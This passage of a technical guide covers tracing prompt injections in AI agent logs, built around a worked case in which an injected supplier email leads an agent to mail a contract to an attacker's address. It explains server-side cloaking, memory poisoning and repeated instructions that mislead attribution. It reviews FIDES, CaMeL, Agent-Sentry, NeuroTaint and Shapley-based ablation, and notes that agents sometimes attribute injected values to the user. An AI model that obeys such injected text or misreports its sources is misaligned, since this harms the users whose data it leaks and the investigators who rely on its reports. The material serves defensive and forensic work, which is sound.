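| Only the address in the agent's log | The agent requested the page |

An archive copy without the instruction is only weak evidence that the agent never received it. The attacker may have added the text after one snapshot and removed it before the next, or the server may have recognised the archive's crawler and sent it a harmless page. A copy from the company's network cache is similarly weak evidence if an employee's browser requested it, because the agent may have received a different page.

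Server logs are useful mainly for timing and size. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows a typical line, which contains the visitor's network address, the time, the path, a status code, the size of the response and the user agent, but none of the page's text. If the agent received 48 KB and browsers received 31 KB in the same hour, the server may well have sent the agent a different page, although compression and personalised content can also change the size. The user agent is weak evidence of who visited because any program can send a false name, although Cloudflare says that well-intentioned crawlers should identify themselves honestly. The time and the company's network address are better for finding the right line. Getting the log also depends on the site's owner, who may be the attacker.

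If the page still exists, the investigator can request it with both a browser and the agent's own fetching tool, from the same network. If only the agent's tool receives the instruction, and does so repeatedly, the server is almost certainly cloaking. If neither receives it, the attacker may have taken it down.

Suppose w1 is gone and the log kept only its URL. The investigator still knows from entry 6 where the agent sent the contract. If that recipient's address appears nowhere in the surviving context, it probably came from the missing page. This reasoning would not work for e2, because nothing in the outgoing message came from it. If e2 were lost as well, the investigator would have no text to recover the instruction from.

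## Labels that follow untrusted content during a run

Recovering a text shows that it reached the model, but not which of the agent's later steps it could have affected. Agent software can record which steps those are as it runs, by labelling each item when it arrives and copying the label to whatever the agent produces from it. Developers built the systems described here to block attacks, but an investigator can also use the labels these systems leave behind.

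### How labels combine

An information-flow label is a tag that records a security property of a piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret, or list the people who may read it. Anything the agent produces gets the combined labels of everything that could have influenced it. If z comes from x and y, its label is

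$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join of two labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. If the whole company may read e1 but only the legal team may read d1, then only the legal team may read a summary of the two.

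An integrity label can also list the people who could have written the data, and joining two labels then merges their lists. This is more useful to an investigator than a plain "untrusted", which doesn't identify anyone. Costa and colleagues' method works with any set of labels that has a suitable join, so an operator could also build labels from item identifiers. A sentence based on e2 and w1 would then have the label {e2, w1}.

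### How one email marks the whole run

Software can track which values go into an ordinary program's calculation, but not which parts of its context a language model used. Costa and colleagues' basic planner, the component that chooses the agent's next step, therefore gives each model output the join of the labels on the entire history and the tool definitions.

In the supplier incident, the context stays trusted until entry 3, when two outside emails arrive. Every later call is labeled untrusted, including any that the briefing needs. If the labels were sets of identifiers, the label on entry 6 would list every item that had entered the context by then. It would leave out only items that arrived later, which the order of the log already rules out. This is over-tainting, where a label is correct but too broad to be of much use.

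Over-tainting also reduces the number of tasks the agent can complete. Costa and colleagues' main policy blocks consequential actions, such as sending money, if untrusted data could have influenced them. They tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. FIDES is their improved planner.

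| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks only slightly reduced the basic planner's performance on travel tasks, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks.

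Giving the model less text can narrow the labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages.

### FIDES: keeping untrusted text from the planner

FIDES stores an untrusted tool result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, which receives the content. If a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails in her inbox to a colleague, the planner can choose the tool and the recipient from her request alone. The call is then trusted, even though the message it sends is untrusted.

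Many tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES gives that work to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels on the planner's context and on every variable in the query. When its next step depends on the hidden text, the planner can request a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and read that answer directly. FIDES records the restriction in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. The planner can also open a variable in full, but this makes the planner's context untrusted.

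In attacks that exploited knowledge of the agent's tools, the basic planner without policy checks allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES without checks allowed 21. With the checks on, neither allowed any. The researchers arrived at these counts after manually discarding cases they thought AgentDojo had misjudged, including some where the injection changed only the wording of an answer.

The test conditions also favoured the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attackers will place their instructions.

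With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later measured how many tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With o3-mini, FIDES finished 50.1%, compared with 35.5% for a basic agent with labels and 24.3% for one that needs approval for every consequential action. The paper's own planner, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, finished 59.1%.

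Prudentia makes tracing harder, however, because it can ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, which relabels the item as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses e2, an investigator who looks only for untrusted items will miss it, so the log has to record every endorsement. The same applies if a system relabels a document as trusted after an injection detector passes it, a possibility Costa and colleagues mention.

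Prudentia also opens all of its hidden variables as soon as it opens one without endorsement. This does not weaken the defence, because the context is already untrusted, but it leaves an investigator with more possible sources of the injection. The labels would rule out e3 as an influence on the planner's decision if the planner had opened only the body of e2, but not if it had opened everything.

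### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts details such as dates and addresses from emails and web pages. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these tags before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value but can't add a step to the program.

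For the employee's briefing, the program would search the mailbox, read files, fetch the page and summarise the results. A step that sends an email would be unnecessary, so e2 could not have caused entry 6. If she had instead asked the agent to send the contract to the address on the supplier's page, the recipient's tag would list w1 as the source, and the investigator would know to check that page if the address turned out to be wrong. But if the quarantined model had extracted the address from the page and the emails together, the tag would have to list all of them.

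Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's fixed plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can inspect a result and then decide what to do next. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to a request to carry out whatever jobs an email lists.

Reports of CaMeL's performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, states that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, but gives no figures. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini and found that it blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% on their measure of legitimate use. That score is probably too low for tasks that an agent can plan in advance. The test combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL scored 0% in AgentDyn's own evaluation, and a small model may also write poor programs. In Sequeira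 and Iqbal's test, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as their own method. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's delay to several steps, including writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

CaMeL's tags may also miss some information flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, such as its error handling, prevent strong guarantees about these flows. For example, if a badly formed date in e2 caused an error that made the program take a different path, e2 could affect later steps without appearing in their tags.

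### Agent-Sentry: a source for every argument

Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and Iqbal built, records where each argument of each tool call came from, without changing how the agent plans. It then compares the pattern with earlier runs to decide whether to block the call. An argument's value alone isn't enough to decide this because, in their tests, one address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list of approved addresses would therefore either let the attack through or block legitimate work.

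The record is a graph with a node for the user's request and one for each tool call. When an argument uses an earlier result, a link connects the two calls, and the record shows whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. If the stated source matches nothing in the graph, Agent-Sentry marks it as unknown and treats it as adversarial. An investigator should likewise treat an argument with an unknown source as suspect.

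The graph also shows how many untrusted sources a value passed through in a row. Sequeira and Iqbal call this the untrusted hop depth. For an argument with the set of sources $s_k$, it is

$$\operatorname{depth}_U(s_k)=\max_{c_j\in s_k}\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t_j\notin\mathcal{T}_U\\[4pt] 1+\max\limits_{a_l\in\operatorname{args}(c_j)}\operatorname{depth}_U(s_l) & \text{if } t_j\in\mathcal{T}_U\end{cases}$$

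Here $c_j$ is one of the sources, $t_j$ is the tool it used, $\mathcal{T}_U$ is the set of tools that retrieve untrusted content, and each $a_l$ is an argument of $c_j$ with its own sources $s_l$. An argument with no sources has depth 0. The formula traces a value back through its sources, adds one for each untrusted retrieval, and stops at the user's request or a trusted tool.

Suppose the agent took its mailbox query from the employee's request, found the supplier's web address in one of the emails, and then found the records address on the page. The query has depth 0, the web address depth 1, and the recipient at entry 6 depth 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as the signature of an injection that has passed through several sources. But an agent that looked up a phone number on the same page would also produce a depth of 2, without any attack. One of Agent-Sentry's detectors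 therefore warns if the depth exceeds the highest value seen in legitimate runs. It also warns if one untrusted source leads to another in a way that no legitimate run did, or if a chain doesn't start from the user's request when legitimate ones always had.

The weakest part of this record is that the agent's own model reports the sources. Agent-Sentry prompts it to do so with added instructions and extra fields, but an injected instruction could influence what it reports. The system therefore checks whether a value the model attributes to a trusted source appears there, and searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce but do not remove the dependence on the model's reports.

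A correct report can still omit the source of the instruction. At entry 6, the recipient came from w1 and the attachment is d1, so neither argument has e2 as its direct source. If the employee had supplied the web address herself, tracing back through the graph would never reach e2. Sequeira and Iqbal claim that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, but an attacker can cause a call that takes no arguments, like the one that cleared the memory in Yao and colleagues' repository example. Agent-Sentry partly compensates by having a language model review ambiguous calls. The model is instructed to inspect retrieved texts that the agent didn't cite, because agents sometimes follow an instruction and then attribute the value to the user.

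On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the rule-based version blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but the researchers had fitted the rules to those same runs. On runs not used for fitting, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. These figures don't measure how often the reported sources are correct.

### What the labels leave in the supplier incident

FIDES or CaMeL would probably have stopped entry 6. Their labels can still help an investigator find the planted item behind a blocked call, or behind a harmful call that somebody approved. An operator could also record labels without enforcing any policy. Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature that labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted. If the log keeps these labels with the item identifiers, the investigator can list the untrusted items that entered the context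 before the harmful call.

Suppose the system had recorded labels during the supplier incident but not enforced them. The company trusts its employees' requests, internal emails and internal files. The table shows which items each kind of label would leave as possible sources of entry 6.

| What the software labelled | Items left | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved content in the context | e2, e3, w1 | Would miss an instruction in t1 |
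| Retrieved content and third-party tool descriptions | t1, e2, e3, w1 | t1 is on the list for every call |
| Content the planner opened, and the source of each argument, if it opened only e2 | e2 for the decision, w1 for the recipient | Needs an agent built to hide text |
| Untrusted direct sources of arguments only | w1 | Misses e2 |

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. FIDES's formal model allows a label on the tool definitions, but its planners always set that label to trusted. If they marked t1 as untrusted, the context would be untrusted before the employee typed anything. An investigator therefore has to check the tool descriptions separately, even when the labels give a short list of other items to check.

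Trusted items can also contain untrusted text. The company may trust e1 because a colleague sent it, but the colleague could have pasted in a paragraph from outside. The supplier may also have drafted part of d1. The labels rule out these items as sources of the injected instructions only if the company was right to trust everything in them.

Labels also have to last as long as the content does. Cai and colleagues report that FIDES loses its labels when a session ends. If the agent had saved e2's instruction as a note and read it days later, the note could appear in the new session with no link to the email. FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

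### Why a labelled path doesn't prove influence

A label shows only that an item could have influenced a call, not that it did. Cai and colleagues object that FIDES would flag the path from a fetched page to a written report whether the page had planted an instruction or the agent was doing ordinary research. On their own benchmark, their tool NeuroTaint had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

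In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a CaMeL-style program extracts a recipient's address from an email that also contains an injection. The injection fails and the program sends the correct message, but the address keeps its untrusted label because it came from the email. An investigator who treated that label as proof of a successful injection would be wrong.

The objection is right, but a list of candidates can be useful without proving anything, as long as it is sound. A sound list contains every item that influenced the call, though it may also contain some that didn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes its labels as a sound over-approximation in this sense. In the supplier incident, a sound list of e2, e3 and w1 would let the investigator set aside the other items and test only those three by ablation.

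A short list that isn't sound can lead an investigator to blame the wrong source. If the list included only the direct sources of the arguments, it would contain only w1. Removing w1 would probably stop the email, because the agent would no longer have an address to send it to. The test would then appear to confirm that the supplier's page was to blame.

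## Rebuilding information flow from a finished log

Labels help an investigator only if the agent's software attached them during the run. NeuroTaint, a tool that Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for connections between what the agent read and what it did in a log without labels. It compares the text the agent read with the contents of each consequential action. If they have nothing in common, it uses a language model to judge whether the text affected the action anyway.

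NeuroTaint needs the user's prompts, the tool calls with their arguments and results, the memory operations and the model's reasoning text. Two of its features, planted markers and labels stored in memory, work only if the operator connected NeuroTaint to the agent before the run.

### Sources, sinks and kinds of flow

In NeuroTaint, a source is any tool whose results may contain an attacker's text, such as an email reader or a web search. A sink is any tool whose use can have security consequences, such as sending mail or running code. The operator lists both in a policy file. In the supplier incident, the mailbox search and the page fetch would be the sources, and the mail tool would be the sink. NeuroTaint would not examine t1, because t1 is a tool description, not a tool result.

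For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint checks for three kinds of flow.

| Kind of flow | Connection between source and action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content propagation | Text from the source appears in the action, copied or reworded | The address on w1 is the recipient at entry 6 |
| Implicit control influence | The source changes the action, but none of its text appears there | e2 causes the email at entry 6 |
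| Asynchronous provenance reuse | The source and the action are in different sessions, or the text passes through memory | The agent saves e2's instruction as a note and follows it days later |

Cai and colleagues define control influence by comparing the real run, Π, with an imagined run, Π′, in which neutral text replaces the source's result. If the sink is call j, there is control influence when none of the source's text is in the call's arguments and

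$$\text{tool}_j\notin\Pi' \quad\text{or}\quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'}\neq\text{args}_j^{\Pi}$$

Without the source, the agent would not have made the call, or would have made it with different arguments. Reuse through memory overlaps with text copying and control influence, because a stored note can affect a later action in either way.

### Matching text in four stages

NeuroTaint looks for copied or reworded text in four stages, starting with the cheapest and most exact.

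**Planted marker.** NeuroTaint appends a unique random string, κ, to a source's result before the model receives it. It then checks whether the string appears in the sink's arguments:

$$\sigma_1=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\kappa\in d_{\text{sink}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A random string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the agent copied text from that source. A missing marker is only weak evidence that it didn't, since an agent can copy an address from a page without the marker at the end. Cai and colleagues expect the marker to survive most summaries, but software that cuts off the end of a long document would remove it.

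Planting a marker also alters the agent's input, which might change how the model acts. If the software computes a hash after adding the marker, the hash won't match the original email or page. Investigators can't add markers to a run that has already finished.

**Longest common subsequence.** This is the longest series of items that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. NeuroTaint divides its length by the length of the shorter text:

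$$\sigma_2=\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(d_{\text{src}},d_{\text{sink}})|}{\min(|d_{\text{src}}|,|d_{\text{sink}}|)}$$

A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match. The recipient's address at entry 6 appears in full on w1, so the longest common subsequence is the whole address and the score is 1.

Anyone applying this formula should compare whole words or unbroken runs of characters. A letter-by-letter comparison that allows gaps would match nearly every long page, because a web page of several thousand characters contains the letters of almost any short address in the right order. Cai and colleagues refer to "contiguous" overlap in one of their examples, which suggests that their software is stricter than the formula.

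**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. NeuroTaint computes an embedding **e** for the source and one for the sink's argument, and measures the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\sigma_3=\frac{\mathbf e(d_{\text{src}})\cdot\mathbf e(d_{\text{sink}})}{\lVert\mathbf e(d_{\text{src}})\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf e(d_{\text{sink}})\rVert}$$

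Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts usually score near 0. The threshold is normally 0.60, but it is 0.85 for text from memory or a document search. This stage links the research agent's memo to the page with the confidential patient note, even though the memo repeats none of the page's phrases.

**Chunk-level similarity.** If a long page about quarterly results has one paragraph telling the agent to copy someone in on an email, the embedding of the whole page will mostly reflect the results. NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences, $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and takes the best score among them:

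$$\sigma_4=\max_i\ \cos\big(\mathbf e(c_i),\mathbf e(d_{\text{sink}})\big)$$

It uses the same similarity threshold as before and adds a minimum for how much of the text must match. Cai and colleagues set this minimum at 0.10 but give no formula for it.

### Predicting the action without the source

If none of the four stages finds a match, NeuroTaint checks for control influence. It copies the context and replaces the source's result with a neutral reply, such as a message that the search found nothing. A language model then compares the two versions and predicts whether the agent would still make the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint flags the source. When there are several sources, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time and reports the one with the highest score, or both if two sources jointly caused the call.

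The answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. The score is the model's stated confidence, which nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. The edited context also still contains whatever the agent wrote after reading the source. If the agent's reasoning after entry 3 included a plan to send the contract, that plan would remain after the emails were removed, and the model might well predict that the agent would send the contract anyway.

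In the supplier incident, matching finds w1 because its address appears in the action. Only the control-influence check can find e2, but NeuroTaint runs that check only when matching has found nothing. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the tool would therefore report the supplier's page and never test the email. An investigator who searches the log for the address makes the same mistake. In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, who had to reimplement some of the methods, NeuroTaint detected 98% of the attacks but located only 40% of the injection points. The order of its checks may partly explain this gap.

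An investigator can avoid the mistake by running the control-influence check on every untrusted source, even after finding a match. At entry 3, that means replacing e2 and e3 separately, because replacing the whole result wouldn't show which email mattered.

Without e2, the model would probably predict no outgoing email, since the employee asked only for a briefing. It might predict the same without w1. The check would then flag both, and the investigator would have to read them to see that only e2 contains an instruction.

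### Provenance across memory and sessions

NeuroTaint can follow text from one session into a later one if NeuroTaint was connected to the agent during both. In Cai and colleagues' two-session example, the agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 in Mem0, a memory system for agents. NeuroTaint stores a label with the saved text to record which source event the text came from. At the end of the session, it also saves its graph of the run, in which each tool call is a node and the links between calls carry the labels.

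On day 4, the user asks for an operations report. NeuroTaint reloads the graph and restores the note's label when the agent retrieves the note. Retrieving a note is normal, so it doesn't raise an alarm by itself. NeuroTaint runs its check when the agent writes the report, which repeats the revenue figure from the forecast. The investigator can then trace the report back through the retrieved note and the memory write to the original document.

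Without such a label, the note can mislead an investigator. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save summaries of what they read. In one example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow for future monitor setups, and the agent saves this as the user's own workflow. An investigator who reads that note would mistake the instruction for the user's habit. When the model writing the notes had no instruction to keep track of sources, between 96 and 100% of the notes saved on tasks derived from the AgentDojo benchmark misrepresented outside text in this way.

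Xu and colleagues therefore have the platform keep the label outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. Each claim in a note gets no more authority than the least trusted item that supports it:

$$\operatorname{auth}(q,m)\preceq\min\{\operatorname{auth}(o_i):o_i\in\operatorname{supp}(q)\}$$

Here q is a claim in the memory entry m, and supp(q) is the set of items $o_i$ that support it. If a note combines the delivery dates from e1 with the statement in e2 about where contracts go, the dates can keep the authority of an internal email, but the statement about contracts has only the authority of an outside email.

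A signature on a memory entry proves who wrote the entry but not what they based it on. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested this with an agent that summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and had no link to the document. Their own system, also called MemLineage, preserved the link by also recording the parent entries of each new entry.

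MemLineage can have a model score how strongly each parent influenced an entry, and it passes on the untrusted label only if the score is above a threshold. The label can then disappear after repeated summarising. In one of the tests, Ouyang and Hou scripted the score to start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each summary:

$$w_k=0.9\times0.7^{\,k-1}$$

The score is 0.441 at the third summary and about 0.216 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the entry still has the label at the third summary but has lost it by the fifth, and then counts as trusted. A real model's scores may fall faster or slower. MemLineage keeps the parent links whatever their score, so an investigator can follow them even after the label is gone.

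All of this depends on the log showing that the agent read from memory. Some agents call a memory tool, but in others the software adds relevant notes to the context automatically, and a log of tool calls doesn't record that. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) reports tests of one attack on GPT-4.1 with both designs. The log showed a memory read before the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks where the agent used a memory tool, but in none of the 141 successful attacks where the software inserted the notes.

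Harmless tasks can also read memory before sending an email, so that sequence alone is not a sign of an attack. Leong originally proposed using the sequence as a detector but later withdrew the idea. Newer telemetry conventions have separate record types for memory operations and document retrieval, so an operator can log the automatic reads too.

If the log shows a memory read but nobody stored labels, Yao and colleagues suggest searching older logs for the call that created or changed the entry, then continuing the trace in the session where that call occurred. They tried this on 45 attacks that crossed sessions and found the injection point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

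The investigator also has to trace where the injected instruction spread. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, identifies the entries that first contained the harmful content by comparing snapshots of memory from before and after the session in which the attack arrives. In later sessions, the agent may copy that content into new entries or add it to existing harmless ones, so deleting only the original entries would leave these copies in place.

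### The TaintBench results

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built. It has 400 scenarios on 20 open-source agent frameworks, and in half of the scenarios text from a source reaches or influences the sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The team ran each scenario five times and counted a detection if NeuroTaint flagged at least three of the runs.

Of the scenarios NeuroTaint flagged, 92.1% had a real flow (precision), and it found 93.5% of the real flows (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The table merges some of the benchmark's categories.

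| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: exact or partly exact copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: a fragment of a longer source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Flow: rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: reuse in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| No flow: source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
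| No flow: the model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No flow: other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every scenario in which the source and the action only shared a topic. This is a serious weakness in a case like the supplier incident, where both outside emails, the web page and perhaps the contract concern the same company. Embedding similarity could link e3 to the outgoing message even though e3 contributed nothing to it.

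FIDES raised many more false alarms because the comparison counts any path from a source to a sink as evidence of a flow. It flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, so the version in this test may not have recognised their tools, but excluding those four would raise its F1 score only to about 0.58. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they can't test NeuroTaint's main claim, and the evidence for its large advantage comes from TaintBench alone.

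TaintBench also suits NeuroTaint unusually well. Its categories largely match NeuroTaint's stages, including in 15 scenarios where the agent copies a planted marker. Each framework has 20 scenarios adapted from a common set of templates, so the 400 scenarios are not fully independent. Two of the researchers reviewed the scenarios and finalized the labels before comparing the systems, which makes it harder to adjust labels to fit the results but doesn't make the choice of scenarios neutral.

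Cai and colleagues also used a similarity threshold of 0.95, instead of the usual 0.60, for what they call "safe-control policies". If these were the policies for scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint applied a stricter test to those scenarios than to the rest. Its precision on real logs would then be lower, because an investigator doesn't know in advance which logs contain a flow and has to use one threshold for all of them.

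Each scenario is labeled by what it was meant to do, even if the agent did something else. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, probably in large part because the model followed fewer of the planted instructions, which left no flow to find in those cases. The paper refers to ablation results showing that each stage is necessary, but the results it gives are recall figures by scenario type, which don't show how NeuroTaint performs with a stage switched off.

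Half of the scenarios contain a real flow, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only one in 100 did, the same error rates would produce more than eight false alarms for every correct detection. These false alarms matter less to an investigator who starts from a known harmful action than to an operator who runs NeuroTaint on every log. Cai and colleagues also had language models review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms but wrongly dismissed eight real flows, while GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61.

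The result for control influence, 37 of 40, is harder to interpret than those for copied text because some of these scenarios may have been solvable by matching. In one, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to a web address, and that address then appears in the agent's call.

A model can also score well on such a test without detecting anything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gave a model only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and tested it on four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The model flagged between 34 and 76% of the faulty runs, but its input was the same for the correct runs, so it would have flagged just as many of them.

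This objection applies less to NeuroTaint, which flagged only one of the 180 ordinary scenarios without a flow. But Mohammadi recommends comparing each control-influence scenario with the same scenario after the influence is removed, and the 180 are different scenarios. For a single incident, the investigator can make that comparison by running the agent with and without the suspected text.

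## Testing which passage caused the action

NeuroTaint has a language model predict what the agent would have done without a passage. An investigator who has the stored context can measure this instead by rerunning the agent's model on that context with and without the passage. In the supplier incident, the investigator needs everything in the context before entry 6 and the recorded call that emailed the contract.

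### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest ablation is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one passage, keeps everything else, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the influence of a passage X on an action Y in the context C as

$$\Delta_X(Y;C)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Here P is the probability the model gives to the action, and C∖X is the context without X. Suppose the model gives the email at entry 6 a probability of 0.8 with the full context and 0.02 without e2. With natural logarithms, the influence of e2 is log(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7. If removing e3 lowers the probability only to 0.78, the influence of e3 is about 0.03.

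The model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, so software can score the recorded call without having the model produce the email again. The software feeds the call to the model and multiplies the probabilities of the call's tokens. Longer calls get lower probabilities, so Kim and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens in the action.

A log score can make a negligible change in probability look important. A fall from 0.0002 to 0.000005 also scores 3.7, although the agent would almost never have sent the email in either case. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain difference in probability, which is 0.78 for e2 in the first example and close to zero in the second. Investigators should report both probabilities alongside any log score.

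The score also depends on the exact wording of the call. If the agent would have sent the same contract without e2 but under a different subject line, the recorded call becomes unlikely and e2 gets a misleadingly high score. Letting the agent choose its next action several times without e2 would reveal this.

### When two passages act together

Leave-one-out can fail when more than one passage is involved. Suppose an action either happens (1) or doesn't (0), and two passages may have caused it. If both are needed, removing either stops the action, so each scores 1. If either is enough, the remaining passage still causes the action when one is removed, so each scores 0.

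Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to share out credit in such cases. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each addition changes the result. A passage's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n passages in a set T, it is

$$\phi(T_i)=\sum_{R\subseteq T\setminus\{T_i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R\cup\{T_i\})-v(R)\big]$$

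where R is a set of passages already in the context and v(R) is the result with only those passages. With two passages there are only two orders. If both are needed, whichever comes last gets the credit. If either is enough, whichever comes first gets it. Each passage therefore gets the credit in one order out of two, and its value is one half in both cases.

A third test puts each passage in the context alone.

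| How the passages act | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Each passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but testing each passage alone gives different results. Leave-one-out scores also differ, but in one case both passages score 0, just as two irrelevant passages would, so an investigator who stopped there would wrongly rule out both. With two suspected passages, it's best to run all four combinations: both passages, each one alone, and neither.

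In the supplier incident, the action required both e2 and w1. Each has a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of one half, so neither score shows that only e2 carries the instruction.

Changing the passages is more informative than removing them. If the investigator replaced the address on page w1, the agent would send the contract to the new address, which would show that the page determined where the contract went. Replacing the sentence in email e2 with one about delivery dates would result in the agent sending nothing, so the email determined whether the agent sent the contract at all.

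An attacker can make the scores much more misleading by sending the instruction twice. Suppose e3 repeats the instruction in e2. The harmful action then requires w1 and at least one of the two emails.

| Passage | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (the supplier's page) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| e2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| e3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The page is credited in four of the six possible orders, because it completes the set whenever it doesn't come first. Each email is credited in only one, so the page's Shapley value is four times that of either email. With leave-one-out, only the innocent page appears to matter. The investigator would have to remove e2 and e3 together to see that the emails mattered, so it helps to group passages that make the same request before running any test.

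### TracLLM: searching a long context

Computing exact Shapley values for 200 passages is impossible in practice because it requires testing every subset. Researchers usually estimate them from random orderings of the passages, but even this is slow when each test involves a long text. TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages and discarding the groups that seem unimportant.

Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential. TracLLM keeps halving the context until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring, splits those in half and repeats. Each round scores at most ten groups, and after six rounds each remaining group is a single passage.

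When calculating Shapley values, TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the changes it records for each passage, because a passage that matters only in combination with another adds nothing in many of the orders, which lowers its average. In the example with the repeated instruction, this would raise e2 and e3 from 1/6 to about 5/6, and w1 to 1. TracLLM runs the search separately with leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the scores of passages on their own, then gives each passage the highest score it receives.

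Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if all of them are needed to cause the action or if any one is enough, as long as the search can return at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof doesn't cover cases that mix these two conditions, such as the repeated instruction. They also assume that the model's output depends cleanly on which passages are present, but real models are less predictable.

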